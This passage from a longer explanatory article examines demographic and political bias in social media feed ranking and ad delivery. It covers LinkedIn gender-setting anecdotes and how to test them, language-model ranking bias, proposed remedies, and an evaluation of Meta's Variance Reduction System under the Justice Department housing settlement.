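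However, proxy features can't explain every reported gain. Switching the gender setting doesn't change a woman's job, network or writing style. Social Media Today notes that viewers' prejudice is an unlikely explanation when the name and photo stay the same. So if Taylor's and Ayling's gains came from the setting, LinkedIn's denial was wrong. Cornish also changed the words that the software processes, so her gain could be real even if the denial was true.

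LinkedIn's claim that gender did not influence distribution is stronger, because it could also rule out bias through proxies. But outsiders can't check it, and its meaning depends on what LinkedIn compared. If engineers changed only the gender field and got the same ranking, they confirmed only that the model ignores that field. Comparing the distribution of similar posts by men and women would be a better test for proxy bias.

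LinkedIn's fairness framework, described in *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (2023), separates equal treatment by the AI from expectations that a product be equitable. A model could predict clicks on men's and women's posts equally well and still rank women's posts too low, much as the hospital algorithm underrated Black patients' needs. A LinkedIn spokesperson told Rosseinsky that the company regularly checks for gender disparities across millions of posts. A sample that size could reveal even small gaps, but the statement included no results.

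LinkedIn has let outsiders analyze feed data before. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (2025) describes a system that auditors in the United States and Britain used to query 70 million feed ranking events without seeing any individual's records. The auditors examined industry, education and exposure to job ads, but not gender.

No one appears to have published an independent test of gender bias in LinkedIn's main feed. Behzad and colleagues audited LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters, which is separate from the feed. In March 2026, LinkedIn described its rebuilt feed in what PPC Land (2026) called the company's most detailed account of how ranking works. According to RecurPost's *What LinkedIn has published about how the feed ranks posts*, the company repeated then that ranking never uses demographic attributes.

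### Why the reported gains are weak evidence

Some users changed several things at once. Cornish changed her gender setting and also had ChatGPT rewrite her profile and old posts in a more "male-coded" style, replacing phrases such as "clinician advocate" with language about "driving ethical growth". Her test therefore can't separate the effects of the two changes.

People did not choose at random when to switch, but tended to do it when their reach was low. Cornish had spent months puzzling over a decline. Rachel Fairley, a marketing consultant, was fed up with getting between 30 and 300 views per post. Cornish and Maron also reused material that had done badly the first time. A poor result is often partly bad luck, so the next one is likely to be better even if nothing has changed.

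Chance differences between posts can be as large as the reported gains. Carta's *Creating LinkedIn Content Right Now Is Weird* compares two recent posts by its author, which got 28,873 and 181,026 impressions. The second post got 527% more impressions than the first, a bigger difference than Cornish reported, even though it drew fewer reactions, comments and reposts. The article adds that posts can take off as late as the fourth day, so a 24-hour test may pick up delayed views of older posts.

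Selective reporting makes this worse. Suppose 1,000 women switch, the setting has no effect, and each woman compares one post from before with one from after. Suppose also that the natural logarithm of a post's impressions has a standard deviation of 1, which means posts commonly differ from their author's typical number of impressions by a factor of 2.7. About 128 women will see at least a fivefold rise by chance, and about as many will see a fall of 80% or more. If those with big rises are more likely to post about them, switching will seem to work.

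Novelty could also have raised the numbers. Fairley made the switch on International Men's Day, posted about it, and had 55 reposts within two hours. She replied to skeptics that people had to see a post before they could share it, and that her older posts were doing better too. But a popular post can also lead readers to its author's earlier ones.

The feed may have been changing during these tests. RecurPost cites a LinkedIn paper, first submitted in February 2026, which reported that a new ranking model had served most of the feed's traffic for over three months. If the paper's first version included that statement, the new model was handling most of the traffic by mid-November, around the time many of these women were comparing one week with the next.

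### A test with random assignment

A sound test would change one thing at a time, at randomly chosen times. To test the gender setting, researchers could recruit women who post regularly and have each one write 20 posts in advance. Each woman would publish one post a week, with her setting on male in ten randomly chosen weeks and on female in the other ten. Her name, photo, pronouns and writing style would stay the same, and she would not mention the experiment. The researchers would announce their method of analysis beforehand, record every post's impressions after exactly seven days, and publish all the results.

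The number of posts needed depends on the size of the effect. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the formula is:

posts in each condition ≈ 15.7 × s² ÷ (ln r)²

Here s is the standard deviation of log impressions across one woman's posts, and r is the factor by which the male setting multiplies impressions. The table assumes s = 1, as in the earlier example.

| True effect of the male setting | Posts needed in total |
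|---|---|
| Impressions up 100% | about 70 |
| Impressions up 50% | about 190 |
| Impressions up 25% | about 630 |
| Impressions up 10% | about 3,500 |

If the setting doubled impressions, four women could probably show it in 20 weeks, although it would take more to show that the effect was general. Detecting a 10% effect would take about 175 women. If s were 1.5, every number in the table would more than double, so the researchers should first estimate s from the women's earlier posts.

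This schedule would work less well for names and photos, because followers would notice the weekly changes and react to them. LinkedIn could test names more easily itself. According to ByteByteGo, the text LinkedIn feeds to its model includes information about the author, so engineers could replace "Lucy" with "Luke" in records of real posts and compare the scores. No viewers would be involved, so chance variation in their responses would not affect the comparison.

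Neither test would detect bias that works through job titles, networks or past engagement. To detect it, auditors would need to compare where posts by men and women appear when members value them equally, using ratings like those in the Facebook audits.

### Bias from language models

Gallop traced her fall in reach to a change in LinkedIn's algorithm. In August 2025, a LinkedIn vice president wrote that the company had recently added large language models to its feed systems. These models are trained on huge amounts of text before any engagement data, so they could introduce biases they did not learn from LinkedIn's users.

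Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026), in *Polarization by Default*, tested for such biases with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They repeatedly gave each model 100 real posts from X, Bluesky or Reddit and asked it to choose ten. They used six versions of the instructions, with requests such as engaging posts, informative posts or simply a ranking. The models saw up to 200 characters of each post, without author names or engagement counts. In total, the models selected 54,000 posts from 540,000, although the paper refers to 540,000 recommendations.

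On X, the researchers used two other language models to infer authors' gender, politics and minority status from their profiles and posts. Women wrote 40.9% of the posts in the pool, but their share of Claude Sonnet 4.5's selections was about 4 percentage points lower, which means they got about 10% fewer places than a proportional selection would have given them. GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash overrepresented women by 1 or 2 points. The researchers found no bias for or against minority authors, but they couldn't classify nearly half of the authors, so they treat this result as exploratory.

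The political result was clearer. On average, left-leaning authors' share rose from about 18% of the pool to 27% of the selections, while right-leaning authors' share fell from 43% to 39%. Pagan and colleagues write that this inverts the platform's political makeup, but right-leaning authors were still the larger group in the selections. Instructions to choose popular posts nearly eliminated the advantage for left-leaning authors, and instructions to choose posts that would provoke debate increased it.

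The models could not have used authors' traits directly, so any real difference between groups must have come from the text. Pagan and colleagues found that polarization, topic and toxicity best predicted which posts the models selected. Hiding authors' names would therefore not remove the bias.

LinkedIn's published system uses language models to turn profiles and posts into embeddings and trains on members' responses, whereas the study asked chatbots to pick ten posts. Training on those responses could weaken any bias already in the language model, or add bias from members' clicks. The three models in the study gave different results for gender, so those results don't show which gender LinkedIn's model would favor.

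## Remedies and what happened when they were tested

Deleting protected traits barely changed the audiences that Facebook's tools built, so an effective remedy has to change something else. A platform can change what its model predicts, how it ranks items using those predictions or, for ads, how much it bids for each viewer. Few of these remedies have been tested publicly on a working platform, and the best documented one applies to housing ads.

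### Correcting the label

Agan and colleagues propose adding a second model that predicts how clicks differ from what people want. The platform would ask a sample of users how much they want to see particular posts, put the ratings and clicks on a common scale, and calculate the difference. The second model would learn to predict this difference from the kind of post and user, and the platform would add the prediction to the score of every post, including those nobody has rated.

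In the earlier dialect example, the click model predicted a 4.2% click rate for posts with the marker and 4.8% for the rest. If viewers say they want both kinds equally, the second model will learn to add 0.6 percentage points to posts with the marker, which removes the penalty. The platform doesn't need to record anyone's group, because the correction uses the same features as the penalty.

Agan and colleagues point out that a small sample of ratings is enough, but whether it is depends on how precise the correction has to be. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1, measuring the difference between two kinds of posts to within 0.04 takes about 5,000 ratings of each kind. A large platform could easily collect that many for common kinds of posts, but not for every dialect or topic.

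Their second proposal is for platforms that don't trust their users' ratings. It compares two recorded actions, one hastier than the other. In the version of the model that subtracts the penalty, the log-odds are:

hasty action = u − b₁ × g

deliberate action = u − b₂ × g

The two actions differ by b₁ − b₂ for out-group posts. If the penalties are 0.2 and 0.05, the difference is 0.15, and the platform has to add a third of it to the deliberate action to recover u. If the penalties are 0.35 and 0.2, the difference is the same, but the platform has to add four-thirds of it. The platform can't distinguish these cases from click data. Agan and colleagues suggest surveying people about how much thought they give to each action, which could show which action is hastier but not the size of either penalty.

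People also use different actions for different purposes. They may comment on a friend's new job but save a recipe without commenting, and a model that compares comments with saves could misclassify this difference as bias. Agan and colleagues report no test of either proposal.

### Ranking by what people say they want

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) came closer to a test. The researchers gathered the pairs of Twitter feeds that Efstratiou and his colleagues later reused, taking the first ten posts in each participant's ranked feed and the ten newest from followed accounts. Participants said whether they wanted to see posts like each one. The researchers then built a third feed from the ten posts each person wanted most, breaking ties at random.

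Participants rated posts in Twitter's ranked feed only 0.06 standard deviations higher than posts in the chronological feed, and they rated its political posts 0.18 lower. A third feed, built from their answers, was less angry and less partisan than the ranked feed. However, of the three feeds, it had the largest share of political posts from the reader's own side and the smallest share from the other side. It was less hostile mainly because it left out posts attacking the reader's own side. About a third of its political posts still attacked the other side, almost the same share as in the ranked feed.

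In the Facebook audits, by contrast, participants said they wanted own-group and out-group posts about equally, so ranking by their answers would have reduced the own-group advantage. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favor their political side deliberately, while racial or religious favoritism is more automatic. The studies also grouped posts differently, Agan and colleagues by the author's race or religion and Milli and colleagues by the political leaning of the post itself. People may not want to read a post they disagree with, whoever wrote it. The Twitter result therefore shows that ranking by stated preference can increase a bias people are willing to state, but it doesn't show that the method would reduce Black authors' reach.

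The researchers also tried scoring each answer as 1, 0 or −1 and taking half a point off any post hostile to its author's political opponents. A post that a participant wanted still outranked any post the participant was indifferent to, so the deduction only broke ties. It halved the share of political posts attacking the reader's opponents, to 17%, and avoided the increase in own-side content. Participants' average rating of the feed did not fall.

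The adjustment did not reduce satisfaction, partly because participants had only three possible answers, which produced many ties. A platform that predicts preferences on a fine scale would have few ties, so it would have to decide how much predicted satisfaction to give up. Its predictions would also average over similar people and posts and could magnify a gap, whereas Milli and colleagues used each participant's actual answers. They had only about 20 posts per person to choose from, and Twitter's engagement ranking had already selected about half of them.

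### Exposure constraints and re-ranking

A platform can also reorder the model's list without changing its predictions. An exposure constraint sets a minimum share of list positions or impressions for a group, and re-ranking software meets that minimum while giving up as little predicted engagement as possible.

Suppose the five best own-group posts have predicted click rates of 5.4%, 5.2%, 5.1%, 5.0% and 4.9%, and the two best out-group posts have 4.6% and 4.5%. Without a constraint, own-group posts fill the first five places. If the constraint reserves two of those places for out-group posts, they replace the two weakest own-group posts. The average predicted click rate then falls from 5.12% to 4.96%, so the platform loses about 3% of its predicted clicks. Whether viewers lose anything depends on why the out-group posts scored lower. If hasty avoidance explained the whole difference, viewers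 would value the out-group posts as much as the ones they replaced.

Re-ranking works regardless of what caused the disparity, but someone has to choose the target. If the target is each group's share of the available posts, re-ranking would preserve any earlier harm that reduced that share, such as authors being discouraged from posting. A platform-wide target could also miss own-group bias, because opposite skews in different viewers' feeds can cancel out in the total. To correct that bias, the constraint would have to apply within each viewer's feed.

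Re-ranking raised women's exposure in the Last.fm simulations, but after LinkedIn introduced it in its recruiter search, outside auditors still found women underrepresented near the top of the results. Correcting one model may not be enough. *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness* (Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues, 2024) reports that up to dozens of models and rules determined whether Twitter showed a post, and that fair parts do not always make a fair system. Re-ranking at the last step avoids some of this problem, but it can't restore posts that an earlier step removed.

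### Reducing inequality among all authors

Ghosh and colleagues asked whether a platform could track group disparities without knowing anyone's group. They used the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone receives the same amount, to almost 1, when one person receives everything. They report that LinkedIn already uses such measures to avoid product versions that increase inequality among users.

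Overall inequality and group gaps can change independently. Suppose two authors from one group get 10 and 30 likes, and two from another get 40 and 60. The group averages are 20 and 50. If the authors with 10 and 40 likes exchange like counts, both averages become 35, but the Gini coefficient across all four authors stays the same.

The researchers studied 269 million posts from 2021 by about 174,600 Twitter users whose accounts they could match to American voter records. For each day, they calculated how unequally likes and retweets were spread across authors, and how far apart the averages were for groups defined by race, gender or age. On days with less overall inequality, the group averages tended to be closer together. The rank correlation between the two measures reached 0.61 for single traits and 0.78 for pairs of traits, such as race and gender.

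Despite the paper's title, the researchers did not reduce inequality on Twitter and measure the effect. The correlation between overall inequality and group disparity could also come partly from viral posts. If one post from a group of 10,000 authors gets a million likes, it raises overall inequality and adds 100 likes to the group's average for that day. The researchers' main measure of disparity then usually rises too, whichever group the author belongs to. A platform could reduce such chance spikes without helping a group that consistently gets less. A second measure, the ratio between the lowest and highest group averages, had a weaker correlation with overall inequality.

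Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (May 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 2,000 American Bluesky users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who posted very often. Its users saw less toxic content than users of an engagement-based feed, and after the election they reported enjoying Bluesky more. This suggests that a platform can move away from pure engagement ranking without making users unhappy, but the experiment wasn't about demographic groups and did not measure any group's reach.

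### The Justice Department settlement

The most extensive public test of a remedy began on 21 June 2022, when the United States sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act and announced a settlement the same day. Almost six years earlier, ProPublica had revealed that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude African Americans from their audiences. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*, the complaint alleged that Meta's software relied partly on protected traits when it chose who would see housing ads. The lawsuit was the department's first case about algorithmic bias under the Act.

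Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the act. It agreed to stop offering Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and announced that it would also retire the tool for job and credit ads (Cormican, 2022, *Updating Special Ad Audiences for housing, employment, credit advertisers*). The larger change was to ad delivery. Meta had until the end of 2022 to build a system that would bring an ad's actual audience closer to its eligible audience, or the government would take the case to court. Meta built the Variance Reduction System (VRS) in response.

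### How VRS works

VRS compares two ratios for each group, which Imana and colleagues set out in their 2025 evaluation. The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the ad impressions, from every advertiser, that the ad's eligible audience received in the past 30 days. The delivery ratio is the group's share of this ad's impressions. The settlement calls the gap between them variance, though it isn't the variance of statistics textbooks:

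variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Suppose the eligible ratios are 20% for Black users, 15% for Hispanic users, 55% for white users and 10% for everyone else. The ad's delivery ratios are 30%, 15%, 47% and 8%. The differences are 10, 0, 8 and 2 points, which add up to 20, and the variance is half that total, or 10%. To match the eligible ratios, Meta would have to move one impression in ten from one group to another.

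The baseline counts impressions, so heavy Facebook users have more weight in it. If women make up half of an ad's eligible audience but received 60% of recent impressions, VRS's target is to show women 60% of the ad's impressions.

While an ad runs, VRS repeatedly measures the variance and adjusts Meta's bids. In the earlier auction example, an ad worth 2.9 cents in a woman's auction lost to one worth 2.95 cents. Raising the bid by 5% would make the ad worth 3.02 cents, so it would win. Lowering the bid by 5% in the man's auction would make the ad lose there.

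The part of VRS that decides whether to raise or lower a bid receives the latest variance measurement and an embedding that summarizes the viewer, but not the viewer's race or gender. Meta trained it to predict which adjustment will reduce the variance. It can work only if the embedding carries some information about the viewer's group, so VRS relies on the kind of proxy features that can cause a skew.

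The settlement set targets for the share of housing ads that must stay within a given variance. Imana and colleagues list them:

| Ads with at least | Gender within 10% | Gender within 5% | Estimated race within 10% | Estimated race within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 impressions | 90.2% | 78.3% | 80.1% | 56.8% |
| 1,000 impressions | 91.7% | 84.5% | 81.0% | 61.0% |

Looser targets make sense for ads with few impressions because chance affects their results more. If an audience is half women and delivery is neutral, about 8% of ads with 300 impressions will miss the 5% limit for gender, compared with almost none of those with 1,000.

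Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and pays with the Justice Department's consent, checks compliance. According to Imana and colleagues, the firm recalculates the results from totals that Meta supplies. It runs no test ads and receives no information about costs, so it can catch arithmetic errors more easily than errors in the totals themselves.

### An outside test

Imana and colleagues tested VRS by running the same ad twice, once as an ordinary ad and once declared as a housing ad, which switches VRS on. The six ads promoted golf, two universities, insurance, a financial product and a hair product stereotypically associated with Black women, so none was actually for housing. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget, to an audience drawn from North Carolina's voter file and balanced by race and gender. The researchers repeated each test with three audiences and measured race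 and gender separately, for 36 pairs in total.

Without VRS, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons. With VRS, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance by gender had less room to improve, because it was already below 5% without VRS in 15 of 18 comparisons.

Outsiders can't see the eligible ratios, so the researchers estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of the ads that ran with VRS. This makes VRS look accurate almost by definition. If VRS had consistently shown ads to too few Black users, the estimated eligible ratios would also have been too low, and the variance would still have looked small.

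A separate check makes that less likely. The average delivery ratio was 42% for Black users, and Black voters made up an estimated 43% of the people on the lists whom Meta could match to accounts. The check isn't conclusive, because it counts people while VRS counts impressions. But the tests show that VRS delivered six very different ads to similar audiences, which ordinary delivery had not done.

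The improvement came with drawbacks for advertisers and users. On average, ads with VRS reached 9.8% fewer people, and the cost per person reached rose by 12.0%. Because each ad had a fixed budget, these figures largely reflect the same effect. The two versions of an ad ran to different audiences to keep them from competing with each other, so other advertisers' bids could have affected the results for any single pair. The comparison also can't separate the effects of VRS from those of anything else Meta does differently with housing ads.

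Meta had voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit ads, but the researchers found that it had much less effect there. Black users received 43–44% of the hair product ad's impressions when the researchers declared it as a housing ad and 55–60% when they declared it as a job or credit ad, close to the 60–65% without VRS. Meta has no legal obligation to meet the housing targets for job and credit ads, so it may have set looser limits. This finding rests on one ad shown to three audiences, and Meta might treat a real job ad differently.

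### Levelling down

A platform can close a gap by giving the better-off group less. If an ad that reached 700 women and 300 men now reaches 290 of each, the disparity is gone but neither group is better off. Philosophers and lawyers call this levelling down, and the settlement's targets do not prevent it.

Imana and colleagues made six comparisons with the hair product ad. In four, VRS reduced the number of people reached in both of the groups compared. In a fifth, one group lost a lot of reach without a corresponding gain for the other. Lost reach hardly matters for a hair product, but if a housing ad lost reach in both groups, fewer people in each would hear about a home. The researchers recommend requiring that VRS not reduce an ad's total impressions.

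Counting impressions creates another loophole. Imana and colleagues point out that an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have as many impressions among women as among men. They recommend measuring reach, the number of different people who see the ad, instead.

### Missing the largest campaigns

The targets count every ad equally, whether it receives a thousand impressions or a million. Meta could therefore meet them while leaving its largest campaigns skewed. Imana and colleagues had no data on housing ads, so they estimated the possible effect from a sample of nearly 33,000 political ads. For race, 19% of ads are allowed to exceed the 10% limit. If those were the largest 19%, they would account for 78.9% of all impressions.

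This calculation shows what the targets allow, which may differ from what Meta did. The U.S. Department of Justice states in *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* that VRS will operate on all housing ads. Small ads are also more likely to miss a limit by chance, so the ads outside the limits could be mostly small. Imana and colleagues recommend that Guidehouse settle the question by reporting how many impressions those ads received. They also recommend separate targets for small and large advertisers.

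### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues then tested a simpler method. They split each $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and compared the combined results with a single $20 campaign that used VRS. In the great majority of 36 comparisons, splitting the budget reached more people in each racial and gender group, at a lower cost per person.

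The result suggests that a fairer audience can cost less than it does with VRS. However, the researchers knew each voter's race from public records, while Meta has to estimate it. Estimating race with BISG, which uses surnames and addresses, would put many people in the wrong campaign. The researchers also acknowledge that equal budgets don't guarantee equal audiences, because some groups cost more to reach.

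Housing advertisers can't use this method themselves, because the settlement bars Meta from offering them targeting options based on protected traits. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta split budgets on advertisers' behalf, as it already does for other purposes.

### After court oversight

Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have said publicly whether VRS has continued since then.

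The public record had become sparse well before that date. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, a case page last updated in January 2025, lists no compliance report later than December 2024. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, whose docket was last updated in November 2025, shows no court filing after January 2023. The lack of filings isn't a sign that Meta broke the agreement, since one would expect none if neither side had a dispute to bring to the judge.

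Some of the related rules remained after the oversight ended. On 27 August, Meta's help pages still had special instructions for housing, job and financial ads, according to *Special Ad Category Self-Identification* by ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. These instructions require advertisers to declare such ads and use only approved targeting options. But the rules govern what advertisers may choose, not how Meta delivers the ads, so Meta could keep them and still switch VRS off.

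Outsiders could check whether Meta still uses VRS by repeating the 2025 tests. The 18 race comparisons used 36 ads at $20 each, for a total of $720. If declaring an ad as housing no longer changes the racial makeup of its audience, Meta has probably stopped using VRS or weakened it.

### Correcting for a trait the platform doesn't record

Most of these remedies require data on group membership, which platforms avoid collecting. A re-ranker can't reserve places for a group without data on who belongs to it, and VRS can't measure a racial gap without some estimate of race. Ghosh and colleagues list several reasons why companies lack this data. The law forbids collecting it in some settings, such as certain kinds of insurance and lending. Gathering it for every user is expensive and puts users' privacy at risk, and inferring it means classifying people who haven't consented.

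In the housing case, the government accused Meta of using protected traits to decide who saw ads, then approved a remedy that requires Meta to estimate users' race. This is awkward because the remedy, despite its opposite purpose, also requires Meta to sort people by race.

As a compromise, Meta uses estimated race only to measure totals, and adds random noise to them so that nobody can work out an individual's estimate. The noise distorts the counts for small groups proportionally more. If a group received 30 of an ad's 300 impressions and the noise added 9, its measured share would rise from 10% to 13%. The same error would be much smaller relative to the count for a group that received 150. Imana and colleagues object that Meta hasn't disclosed how much noise it adds, so it could attribute any discrepancy an auditor found to the noise. They also question how much privacy the noise protects,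 since anyone who knows a person's surname and zip code can make the same estimate.

Some remedies do not require group labels. The label correction that Agan and colleagues propose needs ratings instead, and a platform can reduce overall inequality without knowing which group each user belongs to. Imana and colleagues also suggest letting users turn off personalized delivery for housing, job and credit ads, which would remove the predictions but not the differences in what advertisers pay to reach each group.

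A platform would still need some demographic data to check whether such a remedy had worked, but not necessarily for every user. It could ask a sample of volunteers to report their race, religion or gender, and use the answers only for measurement, not ranking. Agan and colleagues detected a small gap in Facebook's feed with only 662 American participants. Volunteers may differ from other users, however. A sample that size would also contain few members of small groups, so the platform would have to recruit more people from those groups.
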